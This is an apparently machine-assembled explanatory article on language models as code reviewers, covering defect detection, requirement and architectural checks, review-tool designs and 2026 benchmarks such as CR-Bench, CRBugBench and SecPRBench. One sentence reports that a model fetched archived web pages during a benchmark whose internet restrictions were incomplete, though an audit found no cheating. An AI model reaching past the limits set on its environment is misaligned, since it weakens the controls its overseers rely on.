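# Language models as code reviewers: finding defects, checking intent and judging architectural fit

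## What does a code reviewer judge, and how does a language model review a change?

Code review means reading a change to a program before it is added. The reviewer is usually someone other than the change's author. Teams review code to find mistakes, keep it readable and let colleagues know what is changing. For most of the practice's history the reviewer was a person, but increasingly it is a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text and code that can comment on a change much as a colleague would. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in summer 2026 and found that 93% had seen a review bot comment on changes they were reviewing.

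Code review began as a formal inspection, which Michael Fagan of IBM described in 1976. It required a trained moderator, a meeting of a small team and a checklist, and someone had to verify every correction before the code could go forward. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how lighter methods replaced it, partly because later studies found that reviewers discovered most defects while reading alone before the meeting. Open-source projects moved the discussion to mailing lists. Web tools followed, and GitHub, which opened in 2008, made the pull request the usual form of review.

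### From proposal to merge

A team keeps its code in a repository, a store of every version of every file. A developer who wants to change something works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which presents the proposed change and a description for others to review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Reviewers read the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes, and rarely read the whole program.

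Automatic checks usually come first. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one, and most teams have a service that builds the program and runs all its tests on every pull request. Reviewers then comment on particular lines and the author revises the change. This repeats until the reviewers accept the change or somebody closes it. The essay *What Is Code Review For?* argues that catching bugs is not part of a reviewer's job at all. On this view, tests should catch logical errors, scanners should catch common security problems, and review should pass on knowledge of how the team works. However, tests can miss logical errors because they check only what their authors thought to check.

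Suppose that an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel an order. The written request is short: a customer can cancel until the order ships, and the refund goes to the original payment method. A developer submits this diff, in which the plus signs mark added lines:

```
+ def cancel_order(order_id):
+     order = orders.find(order_id)
+     if order.status == "shipped":
+         raise TooLateToCancel()
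+     provider.add_store_credit(order.customer_id, order.total)
+     order.status = "cancelled"
+     orders.save(order)
```

The function looks up the order, refuses to cancel it if it has shipped, credits the customer and marks the order as cancelled. The developer has also written a test that creates an order, cancels it and checks that its status is now "cancelled". The test passes, but the change has three faults. First, when no order has the given number, `orders.find` returns null, a marker for "no value", and the next line crashes trying to read its status because the code lacks a null check. Second, the customer receives store credit instead of a refund to the card they paid with. Third, the function directly calls the payment provider (an outside company that moves the shop's money and, in this case, also keeps its store-credit balances), although all other payments and refunds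 go through the shop's payments module.

### Four judgements and what each requires

The missing null check is a defect because the code behaves wrongly no matter what the reviewer knows about its purpose. To find it, a reviewer needs the code and perhaps the definition of `orders.find`, but doesn't need to know how shops work.

A reviewer cannot tell from the code alone that the store credit is a mistake, because the same seven lines would be correct in a shop that refunds in store credit. The reviewer needs the written requirement to judge requirement conformance, which is whether the code does what that requirement says. Intent is broader, since it includes what the people who asked for the change want but did not write down. For example, the request does not specify whether a customer can cancel an order when half of it has shipped, so a reviewer may have to ask.

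A change has architectural fit if it respects the structure, conventions and design choices of the system it joins. The direct call to the provider works, so a reviewer objects to it only after learning that the payments module exists and that everything else goes through it. Ideally the reviewer also learns why, perhaps because the module records each refund for the accountants. Some teams keep such reasons in an architecture decision record, a short document that states a design decision and the reasons for it. In many teams the reasons are unwritten and only a few people know them.

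A reviewer also judges whether a problem is worth fixing. That depends on how often the problem will occur, how much work the fix takes and how long the code will stay in use, and very little of this information is in the repository. If customers can reach the cancel button only from a list of their own orders, an unknown order number will rarely arrive, but the null check takes only one line to add. Rerouting the refund might take a day, and if the team plans to replace the payments module next month, that work may be wasted.

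These judgements overlap, because an unwritten convention can make otherwise ordinary code wrong. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), each trial used five Python functions with one planted bug each. When the bugs were common mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early or a forgotten leap-year rule, Claude found all five on every run. When the bugs broke a convention of a specialised field that the prompt did not mention, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the convention was. Five functions are too few to support a rate, but they show that the same reviewer can look excellent or useless depending on what it has been told.

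Human reviewers report shifting towards judgements that require information beyond the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of those who answered the question agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem.

### What human reviewers look for and what they catch

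Human reviewers are an imperfect standard. In 2013 Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what Microsoft's developers wanted from review with what they got. Of 873 programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Yet of 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted by hand, only 14% concerned defects, and most of those dealt with small logic errors such as a wrong condition. Just six comments raised a high-level defect, while 29% proposed improvements to code that already worked. Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to reviewers' difficulty in understanding the change. Interviewees said the reason for a change was the hardest thing to work out, and survey respondents rated defect finding as the goal that demands the most understanding.

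*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes that code authors made during review in two projects, rather than the comments they received. It found the same tilt toward maintainability. About three quarters of the changes made the code easier to maintain, and a quarter changed what it did. Code authors took up over 90% of suggestions in one project and 65% in the other, a share now known as the adoption rate. About 1% of human review comments concern security, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024). Much review is also nominal, and *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests drew no comments.

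These counts leave out the problems that everybody missed. To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers plant problems and count how many are found. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) gave 92 participants, most of them professional developers, changes to an unfamiliar Java project. On average, participants found 28% to 33% of the bugs planted in the main code and 8% to 21% of the maintainability problems, depending on the order in which they saw the files. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs, none much over 500 lines. Developers working unaided found a median of half the planted issues. GPT-4, a model now several generations old, identified 42% on average in the same programs.

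These numbers probably understate what a good reviewer does at work. The participants in Spadini and colleagues' experiment did not know the code and spent about six minutes on a review. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82% of respondents said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. An owner of the shop's payments code would likely spot the direct call to the provider immediately.

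The mix of comments also differs between models and human reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified the comments of CodeRabbit, a commercial review bot, and found that 75.9% were about how the code functions and 24.1% were about its later maintenance, nearly the reverse of the human ratio. Counting the useful comments from each would therefore compare two rather different kinds of review.

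### How a model reviews a change

In the simplest setup, a program fetches the diff, adds the pull request's description and some instructions, and sends it all to the model once. The model returns a list of problems, each tied to a place in the code. The program may discard some before posting the rest as comments. Given the cancellation diff, this model could well flag the possible null problem. It could also flag the store credit if the description repeats the original request. It cannot discover the payments module, which is not in the diff.

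One remedy is to fetch more material by a fixed procedure, for example the functions next to the change, or past reviews of similar code. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenCodeReview* that a fixed procedure cannot pursue a question through several steps, such as finding what calls a changed function and what behaviour those callers depend on. A reviewing agent, which is a language model running in a loop, can do this. At each step it chooses what to check, calls a tool that opens a file, searches the repository or (in some systems) runs code, and uses the result to choose the next step. However, an agent with an unrestricted command line may read a lot of irrelevant code, run up costs and reach different conclusions when it reviews the same change again.

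InfoQ's *Alibaba Open Sources OpenCodeReview for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) covered the public release of OpenCodeReview, a tool that engineers at Alibaba built with university colleagues. The tool combines an agent with fixed rules. In the first step, which uses no model, rules drop binary files, generated code and test fixtures. They also drop any file whose diff would fill more than 80% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so a very large change to one file may get no review. Other rules then match each remaining file to a written checklist based on the file's path. A team can replace or extend the built-in checklist by storing its own in the repository. The rules always select the same files and criteria for the same pull request.

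Each file then goes to its own agent, and the agents work in parallel. An agent starts with the file's diff, the checklist, the names of the other changed files and any background the user has supplied. It has six tools. Four let it read up to 500 lines of a file at a time, find files by name, search the repository for text, and view the diff of another changed file. Another records a comment, and the last ends the review. The agent has no command line, so it cannot run the program or its tests. By default, it stops after at most 30 rounds.

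Every comment comes with a quoted snippet so that the program can attach the comment to the right line. Since models often misquote, the program looks for the snippet in the diff, then in the whole file, and uses a model to locate the passage only if both searches fail.

The same model then filters the draft comments in a fresh call. It sees the diff and the comments but nothing that the agent read elsewhere, and it deletes a comment only where the diff contradicts it. Li and colleagues limit what the model sees because they reason that a model rereading its own work with the same material tends to confirm its earlier conclusions. They also want to keep comments that rest on evidence from other files. But this leniency also lets mistakes through. If an agent wrongly claims that a distant function will break, the model can't disprove the claim from the diff, so the comment stays.

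For the cancelled order, this design depends heavily on what people give the agent. The built-in checks cover null errors, and the agent can open `orders.find` to confirm that it may return nothing. It will learn about the store credit only if someone has passed along the original request. A search for other uses of the provider would lead to the payments module, if the agent runs one. A line in the team's checklist, "all refunds go through payments", would make that search unnecessary.

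### Measuring a reviewer

Researchers need a list of known problems, called reference findings, to score a reviewer. For example, a test might use ten pull requests, six correct and four faulty. One faulty pull request contains two known problems and the other three contain one each, five in total. A model reports six findings, three of which match known problems, each in a different faulty pull request. Of the three unmatched findings, one is in a pull request where the model also found a known problem, and two are in correct pull requests.

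Precision is the share of reported findings that match a real problem: 3 of 6, or 50%. Recall is the share of known problems that the reviewer reports: 3 of 5, or 60%. A reviewer can push up either at the expense of the other, by staying silent unless certain or by complaining about every line, so researchers often combine them in F1, the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55

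The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, and complaining about everything therefore earns little.

In some studies, the model gives only a verdict on the whole change. If it rejects every pull request in which it reports a finding, it rejects five, of which three are faulty and two are correct. A false rejection is a correct change judged to be wrong, and the rate here is 2 of 6, or 33%. A false acceptance is a faulty change judged to be correct, which happens to 1 of the 4 faulty changes, or 25%. Unlike recall, these rates don't count problems that the model misses in a change it rejects. For example, the model correctly rejected the pull request with two known problems but found only one of them.

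All of these figures depend on the reference list and on whoever decides what counts as a match. If one of the three unmatched findings is a real problem that the list's makers overlooked, the true precision is 67%. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output, often does the matching because two reviewers seldom describe the same fault in the same words. Li and colleagues scored OpenCodeReview this way, and their results show how much a reviewer's design alone can change its precision and recall. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview reached 33.9% precision and 20.0% recall, while the general-purpose agent Claude Code, using the same model, reached 7.2% precision and 28.9% recall.

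## Which defects do language models find, and which do they miss?

Published recall figures for model reviewers run from under 10% to nearly 80%. Models improved quickly during 2026, which explains part of that range, but recall also depends heavily on which bugs a test contains. Most models will spot a textbook mistake in a five-line diff. They do worse when a line is wrong only because of code elsewhere in the repository, or when nothing fails until the program runs on real data.

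### Injected bugs and real ones

Planting bugs is also a quick way to test models. For *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) made 100 samples by automatically injecting 13 types of bug, such as a wrong comparison or a missing null check, into short code templates. They added 50 real bug-fixing pull requests from well-known open-source projects such as React and Flask. Five models from March 2026 reviewed all 150: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, MiniMax's M2.7 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 Turbo. The prompt came from VibeOps, a review software vendor that employs Raj.

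Recall depended heavily on the type of bug. All five models found about 70% of the security bugs. They found between 12.7% (GLM-5 Turbo) and 24.5% (Haiku) of the logic bugs. Four found no performance bugs, and GLM-5 Turbo found 4.5%. Security bugs probably look easy to find here because the planted ones were well-known types, such as SQL injection, in which a visitor's input runs as a database command.

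Diff size seemed to matter even more. Haiku's F1 was 0.66 on diffs under 10 lines and 0.80 on diffs of 10 to 50 lines, then fell to 0.07 between 50 and 150 lines and 0.04 above that. But the data can't separate the effect of size from whatever else makes real pull requests hard, so they can't establish Kumar and colleagues' claim that size is the dominant predictor. The longest injected diff has 40 lines, so all 100 injected bugs are among the 102 samples in the two smaller groups, and every diff over 50 lines is a real pull request.

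The real bugs did look very hard to find. Haiku, the best of the five models, fell from an F1 of 0.847 on injected bugs to 0.066 on real changes. That drop may be due more to how the real bugs were labelled than to the model. A script, not a person, marked the lines that each fix removed or changed as the locations of bugs, although fixes often include unrelated tidying. A worse problem may be that these pull requests repair bugs, and the paper mentions no step that turns them back into the changes that caused the bugs. If the models saw the fixes as merged, a correct review would often have reported nothing and scored zero.

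In the same paper, Haiku also reviewed 50 other real pull requests from a public benchmark by the company Martian, for which people had curated 136 reference findings. Its F1 there was 0.364, more than five times as high as on the first set of real pull requests. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the pull requests and the judge were different. Still, real changes are clearly harder than injected bugs, and the drop in F1 between them is probably closer to half than to nine tenths.

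### Tracing a bug back to its pull request

A project's history is a better source of real bugs. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) starts from SWE-Bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects and the patches that fixed them. It traces each bug back to a pull request through the lines that the fix removed. The command `git blame` shows the last saved change to each line, and GitHub's records show which pull request that change belonged to. *CR-Bench* excludes bugs whose lines led to several pull requests or to none. It also excludes bugs that a language model judged a careful reviewer could not reasonably have caught. This left 584 pull requests, each of which introduced a known bug. The experiments use 174 of them, from a part of SWE-Bench that people had validated.

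Suppose the shop's cancellation code crashes months later on an unknown order number, and a developer replaces the call to `orders.find` with a lookup that handles missing orders. The replaced line came from the pull request that added `cancel_order`. A reviewer passes the test if it reports the null problem in that pull request.

The method can miss the cause of a defect or identify the wrong one. If the developer had instead only inserted a null check, there would be no removed line to trace and the case would be left out. If a colleague had reformatted the function in the meantime, the trace would lead to that harmless change. This second error seems to be common. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark, CRBugBench. When they had a model check 1,168 traced pairs of fix and suspected cause, it rejected 432.

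In the March 2026 version of CR-Bench, GPT-5.2 found 27% of the 174 defects in a single pass. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and a commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist, on the same defects in November. The strongest systems were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, which each found about a third of the defects when revising their own first reviews. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

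A third understates the state of the art at the end of 2026, because the four models were well behind the frontier by November and had no tools, so they could not open files beyond the diff. In CRBugBench, from October, newer models get a full copy of the repository and can search it and run code. Its public part has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half it surfaced later. Counting only its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 named 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older.

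GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of the bugs that reviewers had let through in CRBugBench and 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2. The close match is partly luck, since the model had tools in one test and a round of self-critique in the other. But the match suggests that the two sets of bugs are about equally hard, and that better models explain most of the difference between finding one third of the defects and finding two thirds.

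Late-2026 models score similarly in security reviews. For *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 changes that introduced a real vulnerability into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, has unusually strong evidence that each change introduced the vulnerability. For most changes, they ran the same attack on the code before the change, after it and after the repair, and required it to succeed only on the version between the change and the repair. Across eight models, recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were within about four percentage points of Grok 4.6. These models had instructions to look for security problems, which an ordinary reviewer may not have.

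Neither benchmark measures false alarms. The models may have seen some of these public bugs and their fixes in training. SecPRBench shows no clear drop in performance on vulnerabilities fixed after a model's training data ends. However, CRBugBench includes 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company. That code cannot have been in the training data, and performance on it was up to 25.5% lower.

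### What the diff shows and what it leaves out

Private code is also harder because fewer of its bugs are visible in the diff. Yang, He and colleagues had a model label each bug by whether a reviewer could see it from the changed lines alone. In public projects 46.1% of the bugs were visible in this sense, compared with 22.8% in private ones. In a regression that controlled for other influences, such as the size of the diff, the odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times the odds of finding one that wasn't visible. So if a model has an even chance of finding a bug that isn't visible, it should find an otherwise similar visible one about 72% of the time. Visibility explains only a fifth of the gap between public and private code. Unfamiliar business rules may account for some of the rest.

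A wrong comparison or an unescaped input is usually visible in the changed lines. Other bugs are visible only if the reviewer also reads a second file. In one SecPRBench case, a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, made a function expect table numbers from one numbering scheme, but an existing caller that the change did not touch still supplied numbers from another.

Some bugs appear only when the program runs, and not on every run. A Firefox change in SecPRBench let one part of the browser write to a piece of text while another part was reading it. The researchers ran the relevant code in the browser, but their memory checker reported no error, so they had to identify the missing synchronisation by comparing the source with the later fix.

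Performance bugs often depend on how much data the program handles. Suppose the shop's order page fetches a list of orders and then looks up each customer separately. With five test orders it makes six database queries, which nobody notices. With 10,000 orders it makes 10,001. Programmers call this an N+1 query. The code gives correct results, and a reviewer can't tell from the diff how many orders the shop has.

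The published studies of performance bugs measure different things, and their results seem to contradict each other. Kumar and colleagues conclude that current models cannot detect these bugs, while the March *CR-Bench* paper reports that every set-up did best on defects affecting performance or reliability. Kumar and colleagues have 16 performance samples and inject two faults of this type, N+1 queries and queries with no limit on how many rows they return. CR-Bench counts any defect whose main effect is slowness or heavy use of memory or processor time, but its filter removes performance improvements before the test begins. According to *CR-Bench-v2*, only two of the 174 defects are left in this group, and Pereira and colleagues now draw no conclusion from them.

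The 16 samples are therefore the better evidence, but they show only that five models from March 2026, given a short diff and no tools, did not report two well-known query mistakes. It is still unknown how well the best current reviewers find performance bugs. CRBugBench doesn't settle this, since it excludes performance work from the bugs found after merging. An agent that can open the database code and check how large the tables are might do far better than those five models.

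Logic errors are a more general weakness. The eight models in SecPRBench had an average recall of 73.1% for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer, and 51.5% for logic errors. A likely reason is that memory errors break rules that hold in every C program, whereas logic errors often break rules specific to one project. Part of the gap may be due to V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, where the models did worst and which accounts for about a third of the logic errors. But even outside V8, every model did worse on logic errors than on memory errors.

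Models are better at finding the bugs that matter more. In CRBugBench, the odds of detection were 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for minor ones, and about half as high for usability bugs as for functional ones. In *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5.2 with self-critique found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones, although two weaker models showed no clear difference. Yang, He and colleagues think this is because training and instructions favour high-impact problems. Human reviewers in their data were better than the agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs.

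CodeRabbit, a vendor whose review bot runs on other companies' models, has tested newer models on bugs that span several files. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra caught 61.3% of all labelled bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0% and Claude Opus 5 50.2%. On a harder cross-file subset, they caught 57.1%, 47.6% and 42.9% respectively. These percentages match 12, 10 and 9 bugs out of 21, so GPT-6 Astra's lead on this subset may be only two or three bugs. The ranking also conflicts with CRBugBench, where Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 14 points. The two tests ran the models in different review systems, and CodeRabbit counted a bug as caught only if a developer could act on the finding.

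### Large diffs and scattered causes

CRBugBench tests the effect of diff size more fairly than Kumar and colleagues could, because all its changes are real. Bugs in larger diffs were still harder to detect. With other factors held constant, each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines multiplied the odds of detection by 0.59, which would lower a 70% chance of detection to 58%. That reduction matters, but it is much smaller than the drop from 0.80 to 0.07. Bugs were also harder to detect in changes that mixed source code, tests and configuration files. Repository size made no significant difference, perhaps because a reviewer needs only the part around the change.

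Yang, Yang and colleagues found only a weak link between the size of a change and detection, though they had excluded changes of more than 30 files or 2,000 lines. The number of files a reviewer needed to understand the flaw mattered more. Recall was about 70% when one file was enough and under 40% when it took five or more, even among diffs of similar length. The common advice to split large pull requests should therefore help when the extra lines are a distraction. It may not help when the bug lies in how pieces of code fit together, and splitting could even put those pieces into separate reviews.

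The evidence for a defect can also be spread across several rounds of review, since developers revise a pull request in response to comments. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests whether models can find defects and track them across these rounds. The best model's F1 was slightly above 0.55.

### Right file, wrong bug

When language models miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. In CRBugBench, frontier models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 commented on the file in 91.9% of runs and correctly described the bug in 75%. Finding the file is easy because the diff normally includes it.

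SecPRBench shows the same pattern. In 68% of misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left the program using memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the right file. Four reported that the program never released the memory, which is nearly the opposite of the actual bug, and the three GPT models called the line a logic error. A developer who followed the first diagnosis could release the memory even earlier. Any benchmark that gives credit for pointing at the right line would count these as successes.

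Misleading text in the change causes some of these mistakes. In a task from the browser-testing project Selenium, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Bug-fixing pull requests may mislead reviewers in a similar way. The bugs they introduced had about half the odds of detection, and Yang, He and colleagues suspect that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks.

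Running the code would expose some of these false claims, but agents rarely do it. Only 8% of their steps in CRBugBench ran anything, while 75% were for reading and searching. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than the GPT models, and this helped in a few cases. On a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages. (The benchmark's internet restrictions were evidently incomplete, but an audit of the runs found no cheating.) On another task, the model built part of the program to prove that a library file was missing from the finished package.

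### What searching harder costs

Asking a model to look again can lower the share of useful comments in its review. Pereira and colleagues compared a single pass with Reflexion, in which the model critiques its own review and searches for bugs it missed. Their model judge classified each comment as identifying the known bug, making some other useful point, or noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of comments in the first two groups divided by the number of noise comments. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 5.11 to 1.95 with self-critique.

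The March paper gives only rates, but we can estimate the counts from them. A rate of 27.01% on 174 defects is 47 hits, and if those hits are 3.56% of all comments, there were about 1,320 comments.

| Model and method | Comments | Known bugs found | Other useful comments | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 1,320 | 47 | 1,057 | 216 |
| GPT-5.2, self-critique | 1,118 | 57 | 682 | 379 |
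| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 912 | 32 | 645 | 234 |
| GPT-5-mini, self-critique | 1,505 | 48 | 670 | 787 |

With self-critique, GPT-5.2 found 10 more bugs but added about 160 noise comments, or 16 for each extra bug. It also made about 375 fewer useful comments of other kinds. GPT-5-mini added roughly 35 noise comments for each extra bug. Whether self-critique is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra bugs would have done, but a developer who has to read more noise than useful comments may well stop reading.

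In the November results, self-critique again helped GPT-5.2 find about 10 more bugs, although the difference was not statistically significant. It also raised the useful share of the model's comments from 81.7% to 89.5%, whereas in March it had lowered that share from 83.6% to 66.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge both times. In *CR-Bench-v2*, self-critique improved both measures for all four models.

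The noise label varies too much with the judge and the prompt to establish which result is right. One judge rated 36.6% of a set of GPT-5-mini comments useful, while another rated 95.5% of the same set useful. Under a stricter prompt, the share of GPT-5.2's single-pass comments that Sonnet rated useful fell from 81.7% to 38.2%. The standard prompt is lenient and reserves the noise label for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful. The finding of extra bugs looks fairly reliable, but the figure of 160 extra noise comments is one judge's estimate from one experiment.

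Some models find more defects partly because they report more. On Martian's 50 pull requests, Haiku 4.5 found 56 of the reference problems and Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, found 30. But Haiku also made about twice as many comments (172 against 85), and its precision was only slightly lower (32.6% against 35.3%). Sonnet may have detected more problems than it reported.

Changing the prompt can be a cheap way to improve recall. Many review prompts ask only for important problems. When Yang, He and colleagues asked instead for a comprehensive list in order of severity, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall within its top five comments rose by more than five points, and each review cost slightly less. The change made almost no difference for Opus 5, perhaps because it already reported about six findings per review. Giving a model more time to reason can also help. GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from about 36% to 57%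 between its lowest and highest effort settings, at 23 times the cost.

Special-purpose security tools don't always find more defects. In SecPRBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 8.3 points lower with OpenAI's Codex Security plugin than with OpenAI's general coding agent, mostly because the plugin more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost.

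Extra review time can also go into discarding weak comments. In CodeRabbit's own test on 105 known issues, Claude Fable 5.1 found almost as many issues as Fable 5 with 87 fewer comments, but took about 19 minutes per review instead of 12.5 minutes. CodeRabbit had changed its review system between the two tests, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

### Do several models find more than one?

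If different models miss different bugs, a team could run several and combine their findings. Kumar and colleagues report that this makes reviews worse, but their recall figures are inconsistent with the method they describe. They say they kept every finding from either model, yet recall was 0.293 for Haiku alone and 0.226 for Haiku combined with Sonnet. Adding findings to a list doesn't remove any bugs already on it, so it can't lower recall.

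The most likely explanation is that they scored the combinations by a stricter rule. Haiku has 92 matches in their main results but only 61 in their breakdown by programming language. With 61 matches, Haiku's recall would be about 0.17, and all four combinations would have higher recall.

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, argues for combining reviews from several models. Between April and June 2026, a software team had two to four models independently review each of 18 pieces of work. The models came from five providers, and their reviews found 154 confirmed issues. Of these issues, 56.5% were each found by only one model, and no model found more than about 64% of the issues in the code it reviewed. On average, models from one provider found 33.6% of all the issues, and models from two providers together found 57.1%.

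Those averages exaggerate the benefit of a second provider. The answer key consists almost entirely of issues the models found, so all five providers together necessarily reach 100%. The calculation also counts a provider as missing every issue in code it never reviewed. Google's Gemini 3.1, for instance, reviewed work containing 39 of the 154 issues and found six, a recall of 15.4%, but the average counts it as 3.9%. Some of the apparent gain therefore comes from the second provider reviewing code that the first did not. A Claude model also helped draft the answer key, which is one reason Stone declines to rank the models.

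Stone had no repeated reviews of identical code by the same model, so the data can't show whether a review by a different model adds more than a second review by the same one. CRBugBench tests this directly. In a single review, GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 49.0% of those they had let through. Merging three of its own reviews raised these figures to 68.0% and 53.6%. Merging one review each from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 66.8% and 52.8%. Mixing model families was therefore no better than repeating one model. Both approaches cost more than three times as much as a single review, and the comprehensive prompt did better than either.

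This doesn't show that the models miss exactly the same defects. In these set-ups another agent merges the reviews into one short list and can drop a correct finding, and only the top five comments count. Results from companies that combine models don't isolate the effect of combining them either. DoorDash, the delivery company, tested its own review system, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a "scout" and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reviewer, on 105 cases. Its recall, weighted by severity, was 53.6%, against 30.7% for a single pass by GPT-5.5. But the two systems differ in both their models and their number of steps, and the single pass was much cheaper.

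Combining the findings of several models shows which defects they all miss. In SecPRBench, the best of eight models found 207 of the 265 vulnerabilities, the top three together found about nine in ten, and the top four found 241. Adding the other four models brought the total to only 242. If the models' misses were independent, fewer than one vulnerability would be expected to escape all eight, but 23 did, and 13 of those were logic errors.

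## How well do models handle style, documentation and missing tests?

There is evidence that models are good at checking some naming rules, but much of what reviewers mean by style has hardly been tested. Many developers nonetheless assume that models are good at style even when they miss bugs. A fixed rule can settle some questions of style, such as whether a line is too long. Others require reading the code, such as whether a name is misleading or a comment is out of date. The rest depend on what a team prefers.

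### Rules that a program can check

A linter is a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it. It gives the same answer every time, often within a second, so it suits indentation, spacing and line length. *Checkstyle+* (Dodor and Lopes, 2025) cites a 2024 thesis by Dodor in which language models missed violations of many simple rules of this kind. Newer models may do better, but a team with a linter doesn't need them for these checks.

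Naming rules are harder for a linter to check. Google's Java style guide requires each word in a method name after the first to start with a capital letter. The linter Checkstyle accepts `checkperfectsquare` because it can't detect the boundaries between English words. A model can recognize the separate words and will suggest `checkPerfectSquare`.

Dodor and Lopes assigned nine rules about names and documentation to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to Checkstyle. They compared the two on 380 Java files containing 1,436 violations of those nine rules. Checkstyle found 1,052 of them, a recall of 73%, and Gemini found all but two. Neither raised more than two false alarms.

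Gemini's near-perfect score probably overstates its performance. In a trial on ten files, with the same temperature setting, it found 88% of violations on average. Some of the violations Checkstyle missed also don't require understanding English, such as constants named `mod` instead of `MOD`, which a better rule would catch. Gemini took 47 seconds per file, compared with 0.9 seconds for Checkstyle.

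Kumar and colleagues' results for "best practice" problems seem to show the opposite, but they provide almost no evidence about style. In their test of five models from March 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 6.7% of these problems and the other four models found none. Only 5 of the 150 samples belong to this category, and a single match out of 15 would give 6.7%. None of the injected faults that they list involves naming, formatting or comments.

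### Names and comments that mislead

Suppose the shop's developer had written the comment "refund the original card" above the line that adds store credit. A linter can check that a comment exists and ends with a full stop, but not that it is true. A model can compare the comment with the code and detect the mismatch, but it would need the original request to determine which is wrong.

How often models notice inaccurate comments and summaries is much less clear. Dodor and Lopes included a rule about method summaries partly because judging a summary's accuracy takes some understanding of language, but none of their files had an inaccurate summary. In the Selenium task from Yang, He and colleagues, every model approved a condition that contradicted its comment. This is only one case, but it shows that a model may rely on a comment instead of checking it against the code.

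Research on outdated comments has mostly used older, specialised models. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (2025) breaks each code change into a sequence of replacements, deletions and additions, which makes it easier to relate the change to the old comment. Its F1 was 4% to 11% higher than that of fine-tuned versions of three open models, including CodeLlama. All three are now much weaker than the best models, so the result is better evidence about how to present a change to a model than about what current reviewers miss. Models can also write outdated comments. *LLMCup* (2025) gives an example in which a method's return type changed and two automated tools updated the comment, but still described the method as returning a list of names.

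Misleading names have had even less attention. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) tested five detectors on realistic data and found that they often failed, partly because they relied on the assumption that methods with similar code should have similar names. The paper leaves large language models to future work.

### Team preferences

A linter can enforce preferences that somebody has written down as rules, but a model tends to apply others that nobody asked for. Dodor and Lopes could not fully stop Gemini from adding advice beyond the nine rules, such as complaints about one-letter names, so they had the model label this advice as "warnings" and did not count it as false alarms. When they ran the tool ten times on the same ten files, the outputs were 92% similar without the warnings and 55% similar with them. A developer who submits the same code twice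 would therefore see mostly the same rule violations but rather different advice.

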